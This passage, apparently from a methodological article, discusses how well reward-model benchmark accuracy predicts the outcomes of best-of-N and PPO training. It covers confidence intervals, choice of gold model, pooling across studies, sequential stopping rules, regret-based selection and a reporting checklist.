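A value of 1 means the proxy produced as much improvement as the gold model. The paper uses this measure to estimate regret, although higher values are better.

| Method | Pearson's r with accuracy | Spearman's rho | Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

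The last column shows the average of 1 divided by the outcome rank of the most accurate proxy, so the score would be 1 if that proxy always had the best outcome. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would score 0.31 on average. Choosing by accuracy therefore helped, but Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weak and stress that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different outcomes.

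The 90 pairs contain much less information than 90 independent observations. Each reward model appears in 18 of them, nine times as the gold model and nine times as the proxy. Only ten policies are trained with PPO, so one unlucky run affects every pair that uses its policy. Accuracy is also nearly symmetric, because two reward models agree equally often whichever one counts as gold. For the PPO correlation of 0.64, 90 independent points would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75, while ten would give 0.02 to 0.91. A bootstrap should resample reward models rather than pairs, and a permutation test should shuffle the model labels in one table of pairs, so that whole rows and columns move together.

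The paper's results also suggest that its correlations are considerably uncertain. A later experiment with the same reward models and nominally the same PPO setting gives a Spearman correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. That gap is almost as large as the differences in that experiment between settings of the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point. For several other results, the paper gives margins from 64 random draws of test data, but every draw uses the same ten reward models, so the margins don't include uncertainty from the choice of models.

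All ten models share an architecture and differ mainly in label noise, so the gold model has no size advantage and the errors are of one kind. Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead in another best-of-N test, and accuracy predicted outcomes less well there than across reward models of different sizes.

The choice of gold model can also change the ranking. Shang and colleagues repeated their Llama 1B experiment with a different gold model. Twelve reward models appear in both versions, and their two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.10. When the gold model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the other five reward models from the Skywork V2 series took the top five places. With ArmoRM as the gold model, they ranked fifth to ninth of the twelve. The Skywork models may really be better, or the Skywork gold model's scores may be biased towards models from its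 own series. Human ratings of some of the policies would help decide between these explanations.

| Substitute | What it assumes about the real outcome |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Reward models that choose well among the starting policy's responses also train that policy well |
| Smaller policy | Reward models would rank the same way for the policy that users will get |
| Synthetic gold model | The gold model agrees with people where the proxies make mistakes, and does not favour any of them |

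A study can test such an assumption by measuring the real outcome for a random subset of its models. This also gives later studies an estimate of b in the formula above, although the estimate will be uncertain if the subset is small.

### Getting more information from each run

A small pilot can show whether repeated seeds are worth running. For the Llama 3B policy in Shang and colleagues' study, the standard deviation was about 0.010 across runs with the same reward model and 0.038 across the reward models' average results, so a single run had a reliability of about 0.93. Using one seed for each of 39 reward models would have taken the same number of runs as three seeds for each of 13 and given much narrower intervals.

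Choosing models with a wide range of benchmark scores helps too. If the outcome rises in a straight line, the standard error of the slope is

σ/(s·√n),

where σ is the scatter around the line, s is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores and n is the number of models. Doubling the spread of the scores is worth as much as quadrupling the number of models. Putting half the models at each extreme would estimate a straight line most precisely, but it could not reveal a plateau like the one in Malik and colleagues' PPO results. Spacing the models evenly is safer. Because a wide spread also raises the correlation, the study should report the slope as well.

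Controlled variants of one recipe, as in *DataDecide*, make causes easier to identify. But a study of flipped labels, for example, mainly shows whether a benchmark detects flipped labels. Public reward models differ in many other ways, so a study that uses variants should also include some unrelated models.

Pooling several studies increases the number of models without new training. A hierarchical model allows the true correlation to differ between studies. On Fisher's scale, study k's result is

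z_k = μ + u_k + e_k,

where μ is the average over all such studies, u_k is the study's real deviation from it, with variance τ², and e_k is sampling error, with variance 1/(n_k − 3).

Three studies from earlier sections correlated a benchmark with the quality of trained policies. The correlations were 0.77 across nine reward models, 0.72 across 17, and −0.34 across six. If all three studies estimate the same correlation, the pooled estimate is 0.65, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.83. A standard hierarchical calculation, which lets the true correlation vary between studies, gives an average of 0.58, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.87. It estimates τ, the spread between studies, at 0.44. Pooling helps little here because the results differ so much and three studies are too few to estimate τ well. Two of the studies also share two InternLM2 reward models, so their results are not fully independent.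 Pooling will work better when more studies publish their individual scores.

A sequential design lets a study stop early if the evidence is strong. Researchers have to fix the stopping rule in advance, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5 percent level after 10, 20 and 30 models would give a benchmark unrelated to the outcome roughly an 11 percent chance of a significant result. Pocock's correction, a standard method, instead requires a p-value below about 0.022 at each test. The correlation must then reach 0.70 with 10 models, 0.50 with 20 or 0.41 with 30.

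If the expected observed correlation is 0.7, about half of such studies would stop after ten models, and the average study would use about 16. That saves about 11,000 GPU-hours compared with always training 30 policies. The order of the models should be random within each family and score range, so that the first ten are not unusual. A study that stops after ten models will tend to overestimate the correlation and will have a wide interval, so this design is better for testing whether a relationship exists than for estimating its strength.

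### When a team only needs a good choice

A practitioner can object that this effort addresses the wrong question. A team choosing among a few candidates needs a reward model that works well, and a benchmark can help it find one even if the correlation is not significant. The relevant quantity is then expected regret, the average top-1 regret over the choices that such teams will face.

A team choosing among three reward models can estimate its regret from the nine in Frick and colleagues' study. Across the 84 possible sets of three, choosing by accuracy on human preferences gives an average regret of 5.2 Arena points, compared with 16.1 for choosing at random.

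This apparently large benefit depends on one developer's two Athene reward models. Without them, the expected regret is 12.5 points with the benchmark and 13.1 with a random choice. The 84 sets overlap heavily, so having many of them does not make the estimate precise. The differences at stake are also modest, since a lead of 16 points means winning about 52 percent of contests.

Regret can also depend on a few test items. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average reward, because training is then unlikely to make that response more common. For the Llama 3B policy, choosing a reward model by this measure gives a regret of zero, while choosing by ordinary accuracy loses 26 percent of the possible gain. But the two reward models' harm-aware accuracies are 0.930 and 0.926, a difference of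 two examples out of 500, so three more errors by the higher-scoring model would have reversed the choice.

Noise in the outcomes adds an upward bias, because the best observed outcome is partly due to luck. Running the leading policies a second time would reduce this bias.

The objection is therefore right about the goal, but a study still needs enough varied models. A single team could use less compute by training policies with a short list of reward models and keeping the best policy. In Malik and colleagues' study, the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores are all built on Llama Instruct, and the best policy trained with them scores 56.4. If the list instead contains the top scorer from each of the study's three combinations of starting model and data (Llama Instruct, Tulu with only Skywork data, and Tulu with data matching the policy), the best policy scores 59.8, within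 a point of the highest score of 60.7. Either list takes 2,304 GPU-hours. The grouping benefits from hindsight, but a team knows the starting models and training data before it runs PPO.

### Reporting checklist

- The main claim, benchmark score, outcome and test, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
- The number of models, families, seeds and tasks, and how the researchers chose them
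- The assumptions behind the power simulation, and the test's false-positive rate
- Any substitute for the real outcome, with evidence that the two agree
- The stopping rule and the number of times the researchers tested the data
- The correlation with an interval that treats models as the sample, and the results without each family
- The regret from following the benchmark, next to the regret from a random choice
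- Every model's benchmark score and outcome, including separate seeds and failed runs
- The GPU-hours and human judgments that each outcome required
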